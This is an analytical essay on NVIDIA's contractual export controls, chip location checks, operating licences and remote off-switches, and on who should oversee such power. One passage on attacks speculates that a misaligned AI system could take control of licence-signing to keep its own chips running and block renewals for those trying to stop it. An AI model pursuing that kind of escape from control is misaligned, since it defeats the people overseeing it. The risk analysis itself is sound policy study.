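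eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* also mentions a limit on renting GPUs for Chinese AI, but without a figure. The limit of one half resembles BIS's reading of an older rule. BIS now says that since 2023 companies have needed a licence to supply a data centre for a restricted company that uses more than half its computing power. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* objects that this makes the ban retroactive, because the older rule did not expressly mention renting. NVIDIA may have taken its limit from discussions with officials, but nobody has reported that.

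The public threshold and the private limits give different results. Suppose a neocloud owns only H100s and rents some of them to a single Chinese company:

| H100s owned | H100s rented to the Chinese company | TPP rented | Above the rule's 12 million? | More than half the capacity? | Would the distributors refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.6 million | No | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | No | Yes | Yes |
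| 1,000 | 800 | 12.7 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes | No | Yes |

A neocloud that rented 1,000 of its 10,000 chips to Chinese tenants would satisfy NVIDIA's reported limit and still need a licence, because the limit is a share of the neocloud's chips while the new threshold is a fixed amount of computing power. NVIDIA would have to check both. The distributors' condition is much simpler to apply, since a seller needs to find only one Chinese tenant, but it also rules out renting 100 chips, which the new threshold allows.

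Some of these conditions have little to do with exports. A customer whose data centre is behind schedule is no more likely to smuggle chips than one whose data centre is on time, and the power to reclaim the chips mainly helps NVIDIA supply customers who are ready to use them. Faisal does not make clear whether NVIDIA would reclaim the chips before or after delivery. It could send undelivered chips to another customer, but it would need a contractual right to buy back chips it had already delivered.

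NVIDIA was already choosing its customers more carefully. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* describes a report that the company had shortened its list of approved buyers, sent out inspectors and called customers to check that their businesses were genuine.

The market reacted quickly to the combined public and private restrictions. According to Faisal, owners who had bought thousands of B300s, a recent NVIDIA chip, for data centres that served Chinese tenants put them up for resale. The price of renting a B300 fell by about 7% in a month, to $7.19 an hour. These figures don't show how much the sellers feared BIS and how much they feared losing their place in NVIDIA's queue.

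### The Chip Security Act and Foster's proposal

Congress is considering a bill that would require chip makers to do some of what NVIDIA plans to do by contract. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make them track the location of advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Infobae lists three acceptable methods: inspecting sites, collecting sworn statements from customers, or having the chips signal their location when they connect.

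The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Several lawmakers want to attach it to the annual bill that funds the military, and Infobae reports that the Senate is considering this. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The act would apply to every maker of the chips it covers, whereas NVIDIA's announced requirement affects only its own foreign neocloud customers. NVIDIA could also drop its own requirement, but the act would be legally binding.

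The chip industry has opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, objected that the requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. This objection applies more strongly to location signals than to the bill as a whole, since inspections and sworn statements are already established and tested. Signals may still be the best choice for a chip maker with many customers. In September, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded that signals were also the cheapest of the three methods, according to Infobae.

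Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives were more confident in private. He said they readily agreed that the company could comply when he discussed the technical details with them, but never put this in writing. NVIDIA did not confirm his account or answer requests for comment.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection of an informal conversation is weak evidence. NVIDIA's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory is better evidence that the company considers location reporting practical, at least where the owner cooperates. This only partly answers the association's objection, because a smaller chip maker may have no comparable software, and nobody has shown that location signals work on a large scale against owners who try to defeat them.

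If NVIDIA found that 200 chips had moved from Johor to Shenzhen, the act would require it to tell the government. Officials could then investigate the neocloud and refuse future licences, but the act would not let anyone disable the chips, so they would keep running.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to check its licence before connecting, so the bill would need something like the operating licences described earlier. Infobae does not say who would issue the licences or how long they would last.

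NVIDIA would probably fight such a bill. In August 2025, it argued that governments should not require chips to have kill switches that work without the user's consent (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). NVIDIA could legally put an operating licence in its own sales contracts without waiting for Foster, within each country's limits on self-help. But a law that applied to every chip maker would keep customers from switching to an American rival whose chips lacked the lock.

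### What a contract adds to the law

A contract can change faster than a law. The Chip Security Act was still pending 18 months after its introduction, while NVIDIA announced a location requirement in a press release. The Commerce Department can also act faster than Congress, but its new rule gives existing data centres 90 days. The Financial Times report suggests that NVIDIA stopped some shipments within about two weeks, before it had worked out exactly what the rule required. But applying a condition takes longer than announcing it, and NVIDIA's location requirement still has no public start date.

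Suppliers can also use contracts where the government's authority is uncertain. US officials generally need the host country's cooperation to inspect a building in Malaysia, but NVIDIA can make access a condition of sale. The Commerce Department's legal authority over foreign cloud services is also disputable. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to say that merely providing computing capacity was outside its export regulations. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, but Congress has not passed the bill.

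NVIDIA supports legislation to settle the question, but its own conditions do not depend on the answer. If a court struck down the part of the rule that governs cloud services, NVIDIA could still ask for customer lists, because neoclouds would have agreed to provide them.

A chip maker's power to enforce its terms this way depends on customers wanting more chips. Faisal writes that demand still exceeds supply, so how NVIDIA allocates its chips decides which neoclouds grow. A neocloud that is about to close, or that can buy good enough chips elsewhere, has less to lose by refusing the terms. A smuggler who buys chips second-hand never agreed to them.

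The third advantage is discretion. BIS has to show that a company broke a rule before punishing it, but NVIDIA can decline an order because a buyer's office looks empty or the buyer keeps changing its story. This discretion is useful because remote checks produce uncertain evidence. NVIDIA can delay an order while the customer explains a slow reply, and reverse the decision the next day.

### What customers lose

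Discretion also makes it hard for customers to know what they must do. When the Commerce Department permitted sales of the H200, an older data-centre chip, to China in January 2026, it published the conditions, so buyers could prepare for them. BIS (2026) required the buyer to have export compliance procedures, including customer screening, and required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the product. But the neocloud in Johor cannot read NVIDIA's rules about customer lists, so it cannot know which tenant might cause it to lose its next allocation.

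Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that when BIS decides applications for the five named countries under the new remote-access rule, it will consider how effective a country's own export controls are and how well the country works with the agency. These factors leave officials a lot of freedom, but applicants can at least address them and the public can comment on them.

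Private companies may also enforce a rule more broadly than the government wrote it. Suppose a Chinese online shop rents 100 H100s from a neocloud in Johor only to recommend products to its customers. The rental is far below the new threshold and could also qualify for the exemption for recommendation systems, but the distributors in CNBC's report would still refuse to supply the neocloud.

Their caution makes commercial sense. A distributor that wrongly supplies a neocloud risks an investigation, whereas it can sell the chips to someone else if it wrongly refuses one, as long as other buyers are waiting. But according to Faisal, the investment bank Jefferies estimates that the rule could cost NVIDIA between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, so NVIDIA may not be able to replace every customer it turns away.

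The checks also create work for honest customers. Rudometkin told Martin that companies in Malaysia which had already passed background checks had to go through another layer of compliance. He supported measures to exclude bad buyers but worried about "vilifying an entire region". His company earns money from those sales, though he also said he favoured the checks if they got products to the right people.

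A customer that NVIDIA rejects has few ways to challenge the decision. It could sue if NVIDIA had broken a signed order, or perhaps under competition law, but otherwise a supplier can usually choose its customers without explaining why. By comparison, a company can appeal within the Commerce Department if BIS refuses it a licence, although US law exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary court review.

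That matters because NVIDIA has a financial interest in which neoclouds succeed. According to Faisal, it has disclosed up to $32 billion in potential purchasing commitments to neoclouds, and these commitments depend partly on NVIDIA's own approval. The customer lists would also show NVIDIA which tenants are growing and how much computing power each needs. If NVIDIA rejected one neocloud over its Chinese tenants and supplied a competitor it had promised to support, the rejected company could not tell whether security was the real reason. The public also could not tell whether NVIDIA had secretly made an exception for a large customer that failed the same test.

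## Who oversees a chip maker with this power

NVIDIA can already refuse a neocloud's next order without giving a reason. If its chips needed operating licences signed by NVIDIA, it could also stop the chips the neocloud already owned from running. A neocloud with 10,000 chips that each rent for $2 an hour would lose $480,000 each day they were idle. NVIDIA might use that power well, but its customers would need somebody who could overrule it if it didn't.

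### What a company does better than a regulator

A chip maker knows its own products better than any regulator. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe a scheme in which a regulator renews each chip's licence, but they suggest that the chip maker could run the system. They add in a footnote that chip makers could use the same mechanism to enforce their own terms of service.

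However, running a licence system takes different knowledge from judging a customer. One of NVIDIA's largest customers in Southeast Asia was Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. US officials suspect it of diverting chips to China, but it denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang defended the relationship in 2026 and said NVIDIA had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware. But NVIDIA's knowledge of its chips did not keep them out of China. On 3 December Huang told senators he believed that computers with NVIDIA chips were being smuggled there, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. Both of his statements could be true, since the smuggled chips may have come from other buyers.

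Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was harsher. After NVIDIA's general counsel testified in private, he said the company probably had controls "like a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Mast is a critic of NVIDIA, and outsiders cannot check his account of the testimony.

A company can also act faster than a government. Sastry and colleagues point out that automatic enforcement makes rule-breakers much more likely to face a penalty. But they would limit controls on computing power to harms that nobody could compensate for afterwards, such as a catastrophe. If a customer uses gaming cards in a data centre, NVIDIA can seek compensation later. Few of a chip maker's terms prevent irreparable harm, so speed is a poor argument for enforcing most of them remotely.

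The last advantage is that a lock goes with the chip into other countries, where a domestic regulator usually has no authority. But this could also let a company in California decide which Malaysian businesses may run their own computers. Malaysian voters do not choose NVIDIA's board, and a Malaysian court could struggle to enforce a ruling about a signing key kept in the United States.

### Why a company may be the wrong judge

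O'Gara and colleagues prefer public oversight because an AI company under commercial pressure to keep up with its rivals may release a model without properly assessing the risks. A government has less reason to hurry, and it can also arrange for rival companies to follow the same rules.

That argument is about companies that develop AI models, but a chip maker has conflicts of interest too. It can gain by sparing its largest customers and by refusing those who save money with cheaper chips. Sastry and colleagues see a similar conflict at cloud companies, which profit from giving customers too much access. They would have the law determine who gets access and the companies enforce it, as companies already do when they shut down illegal drug markets online.

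Sastry and colleagues warn that powerful companies may capture a public regulator, and that governments have used centralised power to suppress dissent. Even without capture, a company can try to find out what its regulator is doing. In August 2025, NVIDIA's general counsel contacted Commerce Department investigators for information about their Megaspeed inquiry, according to a New York Times report summarised in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. The Times found no evidence that NVIDIA had influenced the outcome. I still expect a regulator to be fairer than NVIDIA in decisions that affect NVIDIA's revenue, but only if courts and legislators can correct it.

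Customers usually protect themselves from a seller's bad rules by buying elsewhere. NVIDIA has the largest share of the AI chip market, but AMD has signed billion-dollar deals with several AI developers, and Google designs chips with Broadcom, so the biggest buyers have some choice. A neocloud that already owns 10,000 NVIDIA chips has much less choice. If replacements cost $20,000 each, it would have to spend $200 million to switch, and its tenants might have to rewrite software they built with CUDA.

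NVIDIA also lacks a public mandate. Its authority comes from its customers' consent, which may be enough for a rule about payment. Consent is a weaker basis for deciding who may train a powerful AI model, because that decision affects people who never agreed to NVIDIA's terms. NVIDIA seems to accept that the government should decide on export restrictions. According to TechRadar, it expressed confidence in Congress and the administration to set them.

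An off-switch would let NVIDIA disable chips it had already sold, which goes further than turning a customer away. Defenders of private enforcement could point out that businesses often refuse customers on moral grounds. Few people think a printer needs a mandate to refuse to print a hateful leaflet, for example. But that customer can usually find another printer, and the first printer can't blank out the leaflets it printed last year.

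### If an attacker gets control

Sastry and colleagues warn that attackers could take over a remote off-switch, as could misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Either could shut down computing infrastructure, cause large financial losses and, in some cases, put people in danger.

They do not describe such an attack step by step, but the licence designs covered earlier suggest how it could work. An attacker could stop chips without NVIDIA's signing key. If each licence lasted 11.6 days and each chip had one spare, blocking all renewals for 23 days would stop every chip that ran constantly. An attacker who stole the key could keep smuggled chips running. An attacker with NVIDIA's separate firmware-signing key could also sign firmware that made chips ignore valid licences, though owners would have to install it.

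A misaligned AI system might seek the power to issue licences for the chips it was running on and to block renewals for the people trying to stop it. This is speculation, and such a system would first have to break into a well-defended company.

Some of this risk already exists because NVIDIA has a firmware key. An off-switch would add a way for chips to stop without anyone changing anything on them.

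The baseline of permitted uses in the FlexHEG design would limit the damage from an attack. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that this baseline could include approved jobs as well as work in small clusters. One such job might be answering questions with a model that authorities had already judged safe. A hospital could then keep analysing scans during an attack.

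Sastry and colleagues conclude that remote enforcement may be worth these risks only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. Breaking NVIDIA's pricing rules does not cause harm close to that level.

### Rivals and disfavoured customers

A dominant supplier could use its terms to keep customers away from its competitors. Suppose the neocloud with 10,000 NVIDIA chips plans to buy 2,000 from AMD. NVIDIA could refuse its next order, which would limit the neocloud's growth. With an off-switch, NVIDIA could also threaten the neocloud's current income. It might find a late location report, treat it as a breach and delay the next licences for three days, which would cost the neocloud $1.44 million. NVIDIA probably wouldn't need to do this often, because other customers would notice.

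The US Justice Department is already investigating whether NVIDIA has pressured its customers, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The investigation began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. It covers NVIDIA's sales practices, investments and acquisitions, including its planned $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. NVIDIA expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

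Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that investigators have explored whether NVIDIA unfairly offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and its Groq processors. Groq is a chip startup whose technology NVIDIA licensed in 2025. If NVIDIA did this, it used its control over scarce chips to sell other products, and a chip maker could use control over renewals for the same purpose.

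Semafor, citing two administration officials, reported in November 2026 that the Justice Department's investigation of NVIDIA was active but did not establish what it covered, according to NDTV Profit. The department has not publicly accused NVIDIA of anything and may never bring a case. NVIDIA declined to comment.

China's market regulator went further in September 2025, announcing a preliminary finding that NVIDIA had broken China's antitrust law and the conditions attached to its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. In November 2025 the White House said that China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, so the outcome of the case may have depended as much on trade talks as on NVIDIA's conduct.

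Antitrust law is a slow way to protect a customer whose chips have stopped working. Justice Department staff investigations often take years, and a neocloud could go bankrupt in months. Authorities also have to show harm to competition, while NVIDIA could point to a real breach of its terms. For example, if 100 neoclouds had filed late location reports, NVIDIA could abuse its power by restricting only the one that bought from AMD.

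### When a government gives the order

Any government with authority over a chip maker could order it to use an off-switch. If the US government ordered NVIDIA to stop chips in a foreign country today, NVIDIA would have to write new firmware and persuade the owners to install it. If the chips depended on licences, NVIDIA would only have to stop signing new ones. With the licences in the earlier example, chips in constant use would stop within 12 to 23 days. The reason for the order could be a trade dispute rather than smuggling or anything the owners had done.

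Pressure can also be informal. Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026, and NVIDIA's board reinstated him after President Trump pressed it to, according to The Straits Times. Huang told senators he did not believe Trump expected anything in return. Nothing suggests that Trump asked NVIDIA to act against a customer, but if he ever did, the request would come from someone who had helped Huang get his job back.

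Other governments could make demands too. If Washington ordered NVIDIA to stop the chips in Johor and Malaysia ordered it to keep them running, NVIDIA would have to break one country's law. Aarne and Petrie consider letting the government of the place where a chip operates issue its licence, but they point out that this would let governments abuse their power over individual users. The location lock described earlier would be harder to abuse if the chips' messages were anonymous, because whoever ran the landmark servers could not single out one owner's chips. This would protect a dissident's company from its own government, but it would not stop Washington from targeting a whole country.

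The Chip Security Act would give owners some protection. Its draft bars any feature that could disable a chip without due process, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Congress could weaken that protection in a later law, and a chip maker that had already built an off-switch would find it harder to argue that it couldn't comply.

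### The H20 dispute

Foreign governments have started to worry about off-switches even without evidence that they exist. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a data-centre chip designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, Chinese officials cited claims by American experts that the chips could track users or be disabled remotely. NVIDIA denied that the chips had backdoors, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to get in.

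The timing makes it hard to know how worried China was. The Trump administration had reversed its restriction on H20 sales only weeks earlier, and China was trying to build up its own chip makers. A security complaint would have helped Beijing whether or not its engineers had found anything.

CSIS warns that buyers could turn to suppliers they consider more neutral, for instance in France, Germany, the Netherlands or Israel, even if those suppliers' chips were no better. It draws a comparison with the F-35, an American fighter jet that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying or bought fewer of, partly because they worried that the United States could control the jets through their software. They also had other reasons, including rising costs, so the comparison does not show how many sales chip makers would lose because of an off-switch.

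NVIDIA may have little to fear from this for now, because demand for its chips exceeds supply. CSIS cites an estimate that more than a million downgraded NVIDIA chips have reached China through unofficial channels since October 2022, so many Chinese buyers wanted American chips despite the political risk. The warning is more convincing over ten years than over one, because a government that distrusts NVIDIA can pay for an alternative even if it is worse at first.

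### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

In August 2025, the month after China summoned it, NVIDIA published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It stated that its GPUs do not have kill switches and should not have them, and it gave several reasons:

- A built-in off-switch would be a single point of failure. Good security uses several layers of protection, so that one flaw cannot bring down the whole system.
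- Attackers would look for the switch. NVIDIA's GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, where a shutdown could hurt people.
- Customers would trust American technology less.
- The US government had tried something similar before and failed. In 1993 it introduced the Clipper Chip, which encrypted communications but gave officials a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it.

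The Clipper Chip is an imperfect comparison because it gave officials access to private messages, while an operating licence need not reveal any data. The argument about medical scanners is also weaker if only data-centre chips have the switch. But the first reason applies directly to operating licences, since every chip would depend on the same few keys and servers.

NVIDIA also compared a kill switch to a car whose dealership "keeps a remote control for the parking brake" in case it decides the owner shouldn't be driving. NVIDIA was arguing against a government mandate, but the seller holds the remote control in its example, so the comparison is an even better argument against a chip maker enforcing its own terms.

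NVIDIA supported remote monitoring and repair software that customers use knowingly and with consent. It distinguished optional features that users control from controls built into the hardware.

NVIDIA's later requirements mostly fit that distinction. Fleet Intelligence is software that the customer installs, its code is public, and it cannot stop a GPU. The chips would still work if a neocloud removed it. Requiring foreign neoclouds to use it therefore doesn't contradict NVIDIA's statement that its chips have no kill switches.

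The requirement fits less well with NVIDIA's description of good software as optional. NVIDIA had already moved away from this in Southeast Asia. According to Tom's Hardware, cloud companies there reportedly had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. A company could decline and accept lower priority. Under the November requirement, a foreign neocloud may lose its supply altogether if it declines, so any consent it gives is under considerable pressure.

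NVIDIA's distinction would also permit more than its headline suggests, because the company objected to controls that disable GPUs "without user knowledge and consent". A licence check that NVIDIA described in the contract and put in the driver would meet both conditions, and its virtual GPU software already works this way. If NVIDIA slowed data-centre chips over a breach, it could claim that it had never opposed such controls. Customers who want a firmer promise should ask for one in the contract.

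### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues wrote that companies supplying computing power did not seem to use their control for political ends, but might later. The next year, Microsoft withdrew services from a military customer because of how the customer was using them.

The Guardian reported in August 2025, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, ordered a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's other work for Israel, including on cybersecurity, continued.

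Journalists' reporting triggered the decision, rather than Microsoft's own monitoring. An earlier review, which Microsoft described in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft said it did not look at the customer's content in the second review. It relied on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, which supported parts of the Guardian's report.

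Microsoft's leaders made the decision themselves. Microsoft hired the outside law firm that helped investigate, Covington & Burling. In the announcement, Smith did not mention approval by a court or regulator, or an appeal to anyone outside the company.

I think this is the best example in favour of private enforcement. The people whose calls the unit recorded had no contract with Microsoft and little hope of persuading an Israeli court to stop the surveillance. Microsoft had a written rule, investigated a specific allegation and stopped only some services. But the result depended on reporters finding the story and on Microsoft caring about its reputation, and a company with the same freedom could cut off an unpopular charity.

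The case also shows that a supplier has less power over customers who can leave. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre before the shutdown. An owner of chips with an operating licence could not escape that way, because the lock would move with the chips. NVIDIA would also know less than Microsoft did, because a cloud company has records of what it supplies every day, while a chip maker may have little contact with its chips' users after a sale.

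### Ways to limit the power

Each of the main remedies deals with a different danger:

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Secret conditions and exceptions | Helps offenders plan; the company still judges its own case |
| Outside audit | Unequal treatment of customers | Finds abuse only afterwards; the auditor needs confidential data |
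| Keys split among several parties | Abuse or theft by one party | Delays, and deadlock if the parties disagree |
| Court approval for shutdowns | Shutdowns on weak evidence | Offenders keep running their chips during the case |
| Regulator-held control | Decisions made for the company's profit | Political misuse, and distrust from foreign buyers |
| No off-switch | Remote shutdowns by anyone | Diverted chips keep running |

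Published rules are the easiest form of oversight to adopt. NVIDIA could publish its conditions, how many customers it had restricted under each one and how many decisions it had reversed, while keeping the exact settings of its detection tests secret so that smugglers could not adjust their behaviour to pass them. Sastry and colleagues recommend public reports and advisory boards for government regulators, and a company could adopt both. Customers would also need the notice and appeal described earlier, because a published rule does not help a customer NVIDIA has wrongly accused of breaking it.

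An outside auditor could find unfair choices that no single customer could prove. Suppose 100 neoclouds break the same rule, and 20 of them also buy chips from NVIDIA's rivals. If NVIDIA restricts ten of the 100 at random, about two of those ten should be buying from rivals. The chance of eight or more is about 1 in 42,000. If the auditor found eight, NVIDIA might have an innocent explanation, such as more serious breaches by those eight, but it would have to give one. An audit would be much less useful if NVIDIA had restricted only one customer.

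NVIDIA's new internal controls do not replace an independent auditor. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*, in Tom's Guide, reports that the company's board has set up a committee on national security and export controls, and that its chief security officer will report directly to Huang. Huang also acknowledged that he had not told the board about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Staff who report to the chief executive cannot easily investigate a conflict of interest like that, so an auditor should report to somebody else. Sastry and colleagues also recommend legal protection for whistleblowers, who may know about a problem long before an auditor does.

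**Split keys.** Suppose NVIDIA, a regulator and an independent body each hold a key. If a licence needs all three signatures, any one of them can stop a chip by refusing to sign, but if it needs only one, all three must refuse. Aarne and Petrie propose the second arrangement for governments, in which a licence from any one of several major states would be enough. Stopping a chip would then effectively require all of them to agree.

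That protects owners, but it also means that a thief needs only one key to license smuggled chips. To see the trade-off, assume that each holder has a 5% chance in a year of wrongly refusing a licence, a 5% chance of losing its key to a thief, and that these failures are independent:

| Signatures needed | Refusals needed to stop a chip | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance that thieves can issue licences |
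|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 14% | 0.01% |

Requiring two signatures out of three reduces both risks. But the holders may not fail independently. If all three were in the United States, one government order could apply to them all. As in Petrie's design, the protection would also fail if NVIDIA alone controlled the firmware.

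Sastry and colleagues compare shared control with the locks on nuclear weapons, which require more than one authorised person. They also warn that anyone with a veto could block useful work, and may need confidential information to decide. NVIDIA, for example, might not want to show an outside body its customers' plans.

**Court approval.** A judge could test NVIDIA's evidence before the customer lost anything. Courts could not handle every alert, but in the earlier example of 100,000 monitored chips, only 47 alerts remained after a second, independent test. NVIDIA could take those 47 to court and keep renewing the licences until a judge ruled in its favour. In an emergency, the law could let NVIDIA act first and require a hearing within, say, three days. The customer and NVIDIA would still have to agree on which country's court should decide, and a neocloud in Johor might not trust an American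 judge on a question of American security.

**Control by a regulator.** If a regulator held the only key, NVIDIA could not stop a chip to protect its prices. A regulator would also have little reason to enforce NVIDIA's rule on gaming drivers, so giving it the key would probably end remote enforcement of purely commercial terms. Sastry and colleagues propose limiting a regulator's powers by law, letting courts review its decisions and requiring it to reconsider its technical thresholds at least once a year. Those safeguards would mainly protect people in the regulator's own country. Foreign buyers might trust an American agency with the key even less than they trusted NVIDIA.

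**No off-switch.** Leaving out the off-switch is the only remedy that gives attackers and governments no switch to seize. NVIDIA could still check where its chips were, and Aarne and Petrie point out that verification by itself adds no direct power to restrict anyone. But the 200 chips in Shenzhen would keep running, and NVIDIA could still punish the neocloud in Johor by refusing its next order. Because NVIDIA would keep that power, published rules and an outside audit would be worth having even without an off-switch.
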